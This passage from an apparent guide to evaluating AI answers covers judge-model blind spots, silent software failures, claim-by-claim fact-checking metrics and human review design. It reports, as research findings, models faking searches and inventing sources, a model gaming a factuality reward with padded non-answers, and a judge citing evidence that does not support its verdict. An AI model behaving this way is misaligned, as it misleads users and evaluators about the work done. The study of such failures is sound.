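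Wu, Gao and Yang (2026), in *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, tried to measure such cases. They gave four models the same 200 questions about images and let them search the web, search for images, read pages and crop pictures, with at most ten tool calls per question. A judge model then read the full record of each run and marked the final answer. It also looked for six faults:

- answering without properly using the image
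- citing a page that doesn't support the claim
- reaching the right answer through wrong evidence
- running searches for show and answering from memory
- contradicting the image
- inventing a source

| Model | Runs that gave an answer | Right answer | Right answer and no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 124 | 61.3% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 136 | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 133 | 31.6% | 28.6% |
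| GPT-4o | 175 | 22.9% | 22.3% |

Gemini 3.1's drop from 61.3% to 54.0% comes from about nine runs, so few that the true share of runs that were right but faulty could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 13%. The percentages also leave out runs that ended without an answer. Over all 200 questions, Gemini 3.1 got 39.0% right.

The drop covers all six faults, some of which are debatable. Gemini 3.1 had the highest rate of answering without properly using the image, because it often recognised the picture and skipped the image search, which isn't obviously a fault. When a judge from another company reviewed 100 of the runs, it agreed with the original judge about this fault only 25% of the time. That is no better than chance, given how often each judge flagged the fault (a kappa of 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judges agreed 99% of the time about right answers with wrong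 evidence, but mainly because they hardly ever reported any. The study shows that checking only the answer misses some faulty runs, but its figures don't reliably show how many.

Even a program designed to read only the final answer can read the wrong part of the response. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers asked models to put the letter of their chosen option on a separate line, but their scoring program ignored that line and took the last option mentioned anywhere. When a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program scored an option from the explanation. On one test, this gave the researchers' retrained model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points, which they believed and wrote up before finding the mistake.

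### What judge models miss

Judge models became popular because there are many ways to phrase a right answer. A judge usually does well when it can compare a reply with a short reference answer. Moon compared graders with carefully checked labels for 240 replies. A judge model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, while a program that looked for accepted wordings agreed on 83.8%.

Longer answers are harder to judge. For *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), Doddapaneni and colleagues planted errors in 2,400 answers. On average, the judge models, which included GPT-4-Turbo, missed the drop in quality more than half the time. They did better with a reference answer.

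Judge models have improved since then, but they still miss many errors. One FACTS benchmark asks models questions about images, and a judge model checks their answers for statements that contradict the image, common knowledge or a human-written list of facts. Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators. It caught 78.3% of the contradictions, 63.4% of its flags were correct, and it passed 82.3% of the items without a contradiction. These figures imply that about 28% of the items contained a contradiction. In every 1,000 items, the judge would catch about 220 contradictions, miss 61 and raise 127 false alarms. About one in eleven of the items it passed would contain a contradiction.

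Another FACTS benchmark tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document. Cheng and colleagues tried several judge models on 320 answers that people had already checked. The percentages they published correspond to 252 answers that the document supported and 68 that it didn't:

| Judge | Unsupported answers caught (of 68) | False alarms (of 252) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chosen) | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
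| GPT-5 (chosen) | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (not chosen) | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
| Passing every answer unread | 0 | 0 | 78.8% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the three judges in the previous version of the benchmark, had the highest accuracy of all the judges tested but missed 58 of the 68 unsupported answers. The researchers chose the new version's judges by a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported answers. Both were less accurate than marking every answer as supported, but they caught far more of the unsupported ones. The benchmark averages their scores, so an unsupported answer still receives about 42% of full marks on average, before a further check for replies that are too vague to help.

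Sometimes a judge model misses an error because it hasn't been given the material that would reveal it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. The reply looked suitably cautious, and a judge that was given only the reply passed it all three times. When the judge was also given the passages, it detected that one of them contained a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

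Kumar and colleagues tested three judge models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source scored well above the best judge without it. The researchers work for an AI company. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from their theory failed, but this comparison doesn't depend on the theory.

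### Shared errors and panels of judges

A judge model with no source or reference answer has to rely on what it learned in training, so it may make the same mistake as the model it is grading and score the wrong answer as correct.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge made many of the same mistakes, and that each company's more expensive models made them too. The judges graded work against written criteria and did not check facts, so the overlap may differ for factual errors. Some of the overlap may also come from doubtful human labels, because two judges that are both right appear to share an error when the label is wrong.

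Models also tend to rate their own output favourably, which is partly why Cheng and colleagues use judges from both Google and OpenAI on the document benchmark. On the benchmark of factual questions, however, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge, although it and other Gemini models are also competitors. To check for favouritism, the researchers formed a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, which ranked the models in the same order. That is fairly reassuring about the order, because comparing a short answer with a reference leaves little room for favouritism. It is less reassuring about the scores, since all three judges could be too lenient by the same amount.

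A panel of judge models helps more when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each judge catches 70% of errors, and the panel flags an answer when most of its members do. If the judges err independently, a panel of three catches 78% of errors and a panel of nine catches 90%. If they all miss the same errors, a panel of nine still catches only 70%.

Real panels seem to be much closer to the second case. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites work by Kohli in which nine judges carried about as much independent information as two. The usual formula for averaging n measurements with an average correlation of r shows how this can happen:

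effective number of judges = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine judges, a correlation of only 0.44 reduces the effective number to two. A panel can still correct one judge's quirks, including a preference for its own writing, but not a misconception that most of its members share. Adding judges doesn't help if none of them has the source.

### Software faults that become plausible text

Many companies build language models into larger programs and check those programs with ordinary software tests. These tests can all pass while a program sends false statements to its users.

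Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system over eight weeks. (This is not the Wu of the image-search study.) The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs, and one of them looked for themes in the user's notes each night and sent a digest. One night it went wrong as follows:

1. A malformed character in text from the web cut a request short, and the server rejected it with an error message.
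2. The job wrote the error message to the same output stream as its results, so the program stored it as if it were material from the notes.
3. The program gave the stored text to a language model and asked for themes.
4. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There had been no crisis.
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

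A software test typically runs a piece of code on an input the programmer has chosen and checks the result. Here all the tests passed because each piece of code did what its programmer had written, and nobody had tested what would happen if an error message arrived in place of notes. The most important repair was to send error messages to a separate stream.

The study's 22 failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the system's output found about 70% of them. These figures cover every kind of failure, and only four of the 22 involved fabricated text. In one of those four, an ordinary script produced the text after the model failed to respond. The 60-day failure was a backup that didn't run, while the fabrications mostly lasted hours or days.

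The study covers one system with one operator. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the failures, and no independent person checked their classification by repeating it. Failures that the tests caught early were never silent, so they were not counted, which makes the tests look worse than they were. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are also missing, so the longest silent failure may have lasted more than 60 days. Wu suggests that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

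The system had 827 automated checks and 4,286 software tests. Wu reviewed 15 of the failures and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them. Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of them from recurring. Wu also had a language model review each day's output. The model found real faults, including a fabrication, but it once reported that a text had been cut off when it hadn't.

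For months, 67 of the automated checks ran no code and reported success every time. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass.

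## Checking an answer against sources, claim by claim

To check an answer against sources, a checker splits the answer into claims, fills in missing names and dates, and drops claims that can't be checked. The checker then searches for evidence, decides which sources count, gives each claim a verdict and combines the verdicts. A person can do all of this, but most published systems use a language model for every step except the search, and every step can introduce errors.

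The following answer to the question "When did the Sydney Opera House open?" is invented, but its problems are typical:

> It opened in 1975. The Danish architect Jørn Utzon won the design competition in 1957 and resigned in 1966. He drew his first sketch over breakfast. It is the most beautiful building in Australia. Lego also comes from Denmark.

### Splitting the answer into claims

The second sentence makes two claims, that Utzon won the competition and that he resigned. The other sentences make one each, for a total of six claims. A checker could split them further, into "Utzon was Danish", "Utzon was an architect" and so on.

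*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for splitting a sentence into claims. Each claim should be checkable, follow from the original sentence, make sense on its own and be about as detailed as the checker can handle. Together, the claims should cover every checkable fact in the sentence.

One comparison of methods for splitting a text into claims suggests that verdicts are less accurate when the text is split into too many claims or too few. FActScore's method, from 2023, produced 22.9 claims per text on average, and a method that decides whether to split at all produced 1.7. With either method, the verdicts scored about 66 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. VeriScore's method, from 2024, produced 8.3 claims and scored 70, and a model that Magomere and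 colleagues trained to split texts produced 8.1 and scored 72. The comparison is imperfect because the method that produced 1.7 claims ran with different models.

Splitting an answer into very small claims adds trivial ones such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", which are always true and raise the score. Splitting it too coarsely hides errors. On long chatbot answers, the checker using the coarsest method recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones, probably because searching for a whole paragraph mostly finds pages that confirm its true parts.

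Splitting an answer into claims is also hard to repeat exactly. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

### Restoring the missing context

"It opened in 1975" is useless as a search query because it doesn't name the building, so the checker rewrites it as "The Sydney Opera House opened in 1975". Similarly, "He resigned in 1966" becomes "Jørn Utzon resigned from the Opera House project in 1966". A careless rewrite can introduce an error that wasn't in the answer. For example, "Utzon resigned as an architect in 1966" is false, but marking the answer wrong because of it would be a false alarm.

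Many claims also need a date, because facts such as the name of Kazakhstan's capital change. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) therefore attached a reference date to every claim in JSFactCheckBench, their Japanese benchmark for fact-checking models. The answers to 46% of its questions can change over time.

Instead of writing the context into each claim, a checker could give the judge model the whole answer along with the claim. When Niwa and colleagues tried this, four small open models did much worse. One of them, LLM-jp-4, marked 54% of the claims as supported when it saw only the claim, its date and the relevant passage. With the question and answer added, it marked 93% as supported, although its instructions said not to treat the answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected. Rewriting the claim is safer,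 at least with a small judge.

### Dropping what nobody can check

The checker drops the statement that the Opera House is the most beautiful building in Australia because no source can confirm or refute it, which leaves five claims. Niwa and colleagues set aside 9% of their claims in this way, including opinions, recommendations and vague comparisons. A checker can't check "The government allocates a large budget to scholarships" unless the answer gives a figure.

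If the checker drops too much of the text, errors go uncounted, because a sentence without a verdict can't lower the score. A report on a check should therefore state how much of the text received a verdict.

The Lego claim is checkable and true but irrelevant to the question. Some methods remove such claims at this step, and others keep them. We keep it for now because it affects the score.

### Searching and choosing sources

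For each claim, Niwa and colleagues had a language model write a short keyword query, took the top 30 search results and kept up to ten from admissible sites. A query that repeats a false claim, such as "Sydney Opera House opened 1975", may return more pages that contain the wrong year, so it is safer to search for "Sydney Opera House opening date", which leaves out the year.

Niwa and colleagues fixed the list of admissible sites before searching, so that annotators could not pick whichever page suited them. The list has 1,397 web domains, including those of Japanese government bodies, universities, news organisations and listed companies, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. It excludes blogs, and it also excludes two fact-checking sites because a page that already states the verdict would make the test too easy. That second exclusion makes sense for a benchmark, but someone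 checking a real answer can use good fact-checkers. For the invented answer, admissible sources would include the Opera House's own website and newspapers from the time, but not a travel blog.

A list of sources that is too narrow makes true claims look unsupported. Amatya and colleagues checked the same model-written biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. For the untrained model in their study, the average share of supported claims fell from 35% with web search to 14% with Wikipedia. The models' ranking also changed. An error rate from a source check therefore means little unless readers know which sources the checker used.

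### Giving a verdict

The usual verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information":

| Claim, with context restored | Relation to the question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Sydney Opera House opened in 1975 | Direct answer | Refuted (it opened in October 1973) |
| The Danish architect Jørn Utzon won its design competition in 1957 | Supplementary | Supported |
| Utzon resigned from the project in 1966 | Supplementary | Supported |
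| Utzon drew his first sketch of it over breakfast | Supplementary | Not enough information |
| Lego comes from Denmark | Irrelevant | Supported |

Some methods, such as VeriScore, have only two verdicts, "supported" and "unsupported". They would label both the wrong opening date and the breakfast sketch "unsupported", although the claim about the sketch might be true.

Claims that something has not happened need a separate rule, because few pages report non-events. Niwa and colleagues marked such a claim as supported if none of the collected pages mentioned the event. This rule is reasonable for a government announcement, which newspapers would have covered, but risky for anything obscure.

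If the answer cites sources, the checker can start by opening them. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests AI-written investment reports, describes one report that said Britain's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The cited government page gives the date as 3 November. Another report correctly put the price of a company takeover at $35 billion but cited a web page that had never existed. As with Broussard's quotation, the checker needs to judge the claim and its citation separately.

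A real source on the right subject may still not support the claim. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) describes an AI-written legal report that cited a real Chinese judgment to show that a family property arrangement was a gift contract. One of the parties had argued this, but the court rejected it. A checker who only searched the judgment for the words "gift contract" would have found them and missed the error.

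Partial support is more common than no support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models made to real biomedical sources. A judge model found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it at all. A second judge model found no support in 10.6%. The checker needs a rule for partial support, since counting it as full support would more than double the success rate. The checker also has to read enough of the source, because the abstract of a scientific paper often leaves out the methods, numbers and limitations that determine whether the paper supports a claim, according to *DeepSciVerify* (2026).

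### Combining the verdicts

Let T be the number of claims in the answer and S the number that the sources support. The simplest score is the share of claims with support:

precision = S/T

The invented answer has five claims, of which three have support, so its precision is 60%. Precision alone rewards very short answers, because an answer with one correct claim scores 100%. Many methods therefore add a measure of how much the answer says. They choose a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and calculate:

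recall at K = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

With K = 4, the invented answer has a recall of 3/4, or 75%, and an F1@4 of 67%. With K = 10, its recall is 30% and its F1@10 is 40%. The answer hasn't changed, so two F1 scores are comparable only if they use the same K. Amatya and colleagues found the same effect in real answers. They set K to the median number of claims per answer, which depends on the models being compared. The untrained model's biographies scored 44% with K = 5 and 33% with K = 29.

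The name "recall" also overstates what this measure captures, since it counts supported claims whether or not a reader needs them. If the invented answer went on to list ten more true facts about Denmark, its precision would rise to 13/15, or 87%, and its F1@10 to 93%, even though the opening date would still be wrong.

Amatya and colleagues saw this in a model they had trained with a reward based mainly on the share of supported claims. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward, where the maximum is just under 1.

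Removing irrelevant claims prevents this. Without the Lego claim, two of the invented answer's four claims are supported, a precision of 50%. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from real answers, precision fell for every model that answered at length, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general requests.

A stricter rule accepts a text only if every claim has support, as Magomere and colleagues do for individual sentences and short passages. The invented answer fails under this rule, which is fair to a reader who wanted the opening date. But the rule also makes a correct text more likely to fail as its number of claims grows. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another, it will pass a completely correct text with 8 claims 66% of the time (0.95⁸) and one with 23 claims only 31% of the time (0.95²³). Splitting the same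 text into more claims therefore makes it more likely to fail.

Reports also differ in which claims they count in the total. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) gives supported claims both as a share of claims with links and as a share of all claims. If the invented answer had links only for the competition and the resignation, and both linked sources supported those claims, it would score 100% by the first calculation and 40% by the second.

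### From FActScore to ElementCheck

FActScore, published in 2023, established the approach of splitting a long text into small facts and checking each one. It checked biographies against Wikipedia. Amatya and colleagues explain that its splitting method was specific to biographies and that it treated every extracted statement as checkable.

SAFE, published in 2024, extended the approach to other subjects and used web search for evidence. It added a step that rewrites vague references and another that removes irrelevant claims. VeriScore, also from 2024, argued that the relevance step also removed many claims that needed checking. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims and reads the neighbouring sentences as it does, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Because it has no relevance step, it gives full credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the question.

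More recent methods mainly try to reduce the number of searches and calls to a language model. FastFact, from 2025, relies on the model's own knowledge where it can and searches only for the rest. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, start from whole sentences and split only the complicated ones. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model lists the people, places, dates and other things in a sentence, and links each pair that the sentence connects by a fact.
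2. If everything in the sentence is linked, and no two things are more than three links apart, the model checks the sentence as a whole.
3. Otherwise it checks each linked pair. One refuted pair makes the sentence refuted, and the sentence counts as supported if every pair has support.
4. If some pairs remain undecided, the model writes a new claim about just that part of the sentence and searches again.

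Wang and colleagues compared the methods using GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. The first two columns of figures come from 380 answers with an average length of 465 words, and the last two are averages over three benchmarks:

| Method | Claims or sentences checked per answer | Searches per answer | Sentences that received a verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94 | 94 | 96% | 53.5% |
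| VeriScore | 34 | 34 | 74% | 64.5% |
| FastFact | 17 | 5 | 44% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 18 | 21 | 81% | 64.8% |

Guessing would score 50% on balanced accuracy. ElementCheck matched VeriScore with about a third fewer searches and gave verdicts on more of the text. FastFact needed very few searches but left more than half of the sentences without a verdict.

The comparison probably favours ElementCheck somewhat, because Wang and colleagues scored whole sentences and counted a sentence as refuted if a method refuted any claim in it. SAFE checks about three claims per sentence, so it had more chances to raise a false alarm. Larger models did better, and ElementCheck reached 70.4% with Qwen3-235B. Methods that research each claim in several steps may do better still. The one in *DeepFact* (2026) was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on DeepFact's own benchmark.

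### How far to trust the labels

Developers use these scores as training rewards as well as for measurement. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods that train models to be more factual, all with published gains, and could not fully reproduce any of them. When they applied all five to the same 8-billion-parameter model and scored the results in the same way, none improved it substantially. They had less computing power than the original teams and gave one method only about a tenth of its published training, so this is weak evidence that the methods fail. It is better evidence that the scores depend on how they are calculated, because the choice of sources, the value of K and the judge model each changed the results more than the training did.

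Precision can be misleading without recall, because a model can score well on it while saying very little. One of the trained models had learned to answer in a few words, and its biographies contained 0.6 claims on average. It had the highest precision of all the models (37%) but a recall of 2%. Precision also depends on how answers with no claims are counted. On the general requests, this model's precision was 10% if such answers counted as zero and 78% if they were excluded.

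Two of the researchers also checked VeriScore's labels by independently judging 300 claims without seeing the labels. They used only search results and Wikipedia passages. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. The other 35% did have support in the search results, which the judge model had missed.

In this check, "supported" labels were fairly reliable, but about a third of the "unsupported" labels were wrong, so the model's real precision is probably higher than VeriScore reported. The two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims that both could judge. The 97% and 65% figures exclude the claims they disagreed on, so both may be too high for claims in general.

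The relevance labels had the same weakness. The researchers confirmed the filter's label for 99% of the claims it kept as relevant, but for only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant. The drop of 4 to 15 points in precision is therefore an upper limit on the effect of padding.

### Errors in the direct answer

Precision gives every claim the same weight. In the invented answer, the wrong opening date counts no more than the Lego remark, although the reader asked only for the date. JSFactCheckBench lets researchers measure how much this matters, because its annotators recorded whether each claim directly answers the question, adds related information or is irrelevant.

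Niwa and colleagues used 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. They collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven models and split the 170 answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators checked every claim against the same collection of pages, for a total of about $7.50 per claim. If only one annotator found evidence, the label was based on that evidence.

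The sources supported 929 claims, refuted 250 and were inconclusive on 559. The remaining 175 were uncheckable. Of the claims that the sources either supported or refuted, 21% were wrong. The error rate falls to 14% if the inconclusive claims count as correct, and rises to 47% if they count as errors, as they would in a method with only two verdicts. The answers came from models released in 2023 and 2024, so these figures don't describe current models.

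Niwa and colleagues then tested how well six newer models could check the claims. Each model received a claim, without its date, and a long extract from the page that the annotators had used:

| Model | Accuracy on all claims | On direct answers | On supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
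| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% |

All six models were less accurate on direct answers than on supplementary claims, although the difference was statistically significant only for Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Llama-3.1-Swallow. The two groups had almost the same mix of supported, refuted and undecided labels, so the mix doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the questions came from misleading posts, which would make the direct answer the disputed point and the supplementary claims mostly background.

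The overall accuracy hides this gap because only 460 of the 1,738 checkable claims, or 26%, were direct answers. If a checker became ten points worse on direct answers and stayed the same on everything else, its overall accuracy would fall by less than three points. Someone choosing a checker by overall accuracy would have picked Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest figure but was the worst of the top four models at checking direct answers. The simplest remedy is to report accuracy on direct answers separately. A weighted average would also work, but the result would depend on the choice of weights.

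### Citations that support a false claim

Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, argued in a 1970 book that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds. Later trials found that people in the general population who take vitamin C regularly catch about as many colds as everyone else. An answer that repeats Pauling's claim and cites his book will still pass a citation check, because the book exists, supports the claim and has an eminent author.

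Citation scores measure faithfulness, which is whether a source supports a claim, and not whether the claim is true. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which scores citations with a judge model, acknowledges that its score has this limit. *DREAM* (2026) describes a test built around this weakness, with 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false. For each false claim, the researchers chose a real web page that supports it, so that the claim would pass a normal citation check.

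To catch such errors, a checker has to search beyond the cited source for disagreement. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a method that searches Wikipedia, Google and PubMed, a database of medical research, for both the claim and its opposite. The idea is sound, but writing the opposite of a claim is hard. One of the method's examples changes "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" to "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which means the same thing. Another changes a claim about vitamin B12 deficiency to one about a surplus, and both could be true. A person could instead search for recent reviews of the subject, which should discuss the evidence on each side.

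### Search results that mislead the checker

Search can also increase the number of wrong verdicts. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, asked GPT-4o to judge 697 claims from news stories that it had invented, first from memory and then with search results. With search, correct verdicts with sound reasoning rose from 49% to 69% of all claims, but wrong verdicts also rose, from 4.7% to 13%. The share of claims the model declined to judge fell from 45% to 16%. Of the 92 wrong verdicts with search, 55 came from irrelevant results, 27 from bad reasoning and 10 from searches that found nothing.

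The totals conceal a difference between true and false claims:

| | Correct verdicts from memory | Correct verdicts with search |
|---|---|---|
| 165 true claims | 87% | 67% |
| 532 false claims | 38% | 70% |

Search improved judgments of false claims but worsened judgments of true ones. Three quarters of the claims in this test were false because the researchers had asked for inaccurate stories, whereas most answers contain far fewer errors. If the same rates applied to 100 claims of which 80 were true, GPT-4o would judge about 77 correctly from memory and 68 with search. With search, it would catch more of the errors, but it would also wrongly reject or abstain on many more true claims.

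Newer models than GPT-4o seem better at ignoring irrelevant pages. In Niwa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 did almost as well when given up to ten pages as when given only the right one, while the smaller models mostly did worse. But when annotators had used a page to decide a claim, Niwa and colleagues made sure the relevant passage was included, which a real search can't guarantee.

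Collecting more text doesn't by itself make a checker more accurate. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of search results from 10 to 20 in a version of ElementCheck without the second search, balanced accuracy fell from 55% to 54%. Using text from full web pages lowered it to 51%. Adding a second search on the undecided parts of a sentence raised balanced accuracy from 55% to 70%, and the share of unsupported sentences that the checker caught rose from 16% to 52%. Overall accuracy rose only from 79% to 82% because most of the sentences were correct.

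### Judges that answer from memory

A judge model may ignore the evidence and rely on what it learned in training. It can then miss that a fact has changed since, or accept an error that it shares with the model it is checking.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test for this by deleting the evidence. The judge reads a claim and a set of sentences, gives its verdict and names the sentences it relied on. The researchers remove those sentences and ask again, and they repeat this for several rounds. A judge that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". They measure the first reaction as:

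immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first deletion/accuracy before it)

Accuracy here means agreement with the original label, so it should fall to zero once the evidence is gone, giving a sensitivity of 1. A judge whose accuracy fell only from 80% to 60% would have a sensitivity of 0.25. One deletion isn't conclusive because the text may state the same fact twice, so later rounds matter.

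Deng and colleagues found that the models they tested without special training relied more on memory than on the evidence provided. In one example, a model had to judge whether Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers removed the sentence containing this fact, the model still marked the claim as supported and cited a different sentence, which didn't support it. A reader who saw only the verdict and the citation would have thought the model had checked the claim. Training a judge on paired examples, one with the evidence and one without, made its verdicts depend more on the evidence.

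In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three newer models short texts about people who shared a celebrity's name and asked for each person's occupation, age and country according to the text. When the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, none of the models answered from memory. When the text said nothing, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash replied that they could not tell, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17% of the time. The task was labelling, not fact-checking, but a judge whose source doesn't address a claim faces the same choice between answering from memory and saying it cannot tell.

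Almost all of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels (98.6%) were true of the celebrity, so comparing them with the facts would not have revealed the problem. All three models also passed tests that change a fact in the source to see whether the judge detects the change, so that kind of test would not have revealed it either. A test that deletes the relevant passage is more informative.

The judge's instructions also matter. When Wang and Song warned GPT-5.6 Luna that experts would check its labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project, it filled in the occupation from memory 26% of the time instead of 17%. Replacing the name with a placeholder reduced this to zero, as did adding a sentence saying that the person was not the celebrity. But a fact-checker can't use that sentence when the claim is about the celebrity. A placeholder could work if the checker inserts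 it after the search, which needs the real name, and before the judge reads the evidence.

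## Setting up human review

People can notice faults that nobody told a program to look for. In Wu's personal-assistant system, a person noticed about 70% of the silent failures. How much reviewers catch depends on who they are, what they see, which labels they can choose from and what happens when they disagree. Someone has to settle this before the review starts.

Little research compares ways of setting up human review. In the briefing *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, Dungee (2026) found that researchers have paid little attention to how newsrooms evaluate AI tools, and named the effectiveness of human review and correction as a subject for new work. Anyone designing a review therefore has to rely mostly on what earlier exercises did and on working out where their methods could go wrong.

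Three exercises made these choices differently. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran.

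### Choosing the reviewers

A reviewer has to know enough to doubt a wrong answer, or have the time and skill to look it up. The right person therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Suitable reviewer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation or number from a supplied source | Annotator with clear instructions | Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" |
| A recent event | Journalist or fact-checker who followed the story | In June 2025, Copilot said that two astronauts would return to Earth that February |
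| A point of law | Lawyer from that country | Perplexity said that Czech law bans surrogacy, which it neither bans nor permits |
| A local procedure | Someone who works with the local rules | A chatbot explains how to vote in one American county |

The first three examples come from the EBU and BBC. The fourth applies to election questions generally. American voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). A reviewer in another state could easily pass a wrong answer. Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) used experts in 15 countries for *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*.

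Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. The journalists in the EBU and BBC exercise often graded answers that cited their own broadcaster. This made them good at recognising distorted reporting, but their employers also want more control over how AI companies use their content. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study*, which discussed an earlier BBC study with the same design, suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes. A cheaper version would have outsiders grade a random sample of the same answers to see whether they are more lenient.

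### What the reviewers see

Reviewers need the question, the complete answer, its cited sources and the date the model gave it. Without the date, a reviewer can't judge the answer "The Pope is Francis", which was right in early April 2025 but wrong in late May, when ChatGPT gave it. The EBU and BBC told their journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant produced it. They also hid which assistant had written each answer, since a journalist who expects Gemini to do badly may judge its answers more strictly.

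Small judge models did better when they saw a claim without the surrounding answer, but people need the whole answer to notice missing context. A reviewer can check the claims one at a time and then reread the answer as a user would.

Showing reviewers a machine's verdict saves time, but people tend to follow it. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. If the aim is to measure errors, the reviewer should give a verdict first, then see the machine's and record any change of mind separately. A moderator with a long queue may not have time for this. A reasonable compromise is to show the moderator the passage the machine found, without its verdict, although that may be the wrong passage.

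### Independent labels and Cohen's kappa

If two reviewers discuss an answer before labelling it, the more confident one may decide both labels. It is better for them to label at least some of the same answers separately, because their disagreements show where the instructions are unclear or the answers are hard to judge.

The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which they agree, but this can look high when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 answers:

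| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reviewer A passes | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers. But even if they had flagged answers at random, at the same rates, they would have agreed on most of them. Both would have flagged 10% × 12% = 1.2% of the answers and both would have passed 90% × 88% = 79.2%, a total of 80.4%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

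kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.90 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.49. This modest value is consistent with the table, where both reviewers flagged only six of the 16 answers that at least one of them flagged.

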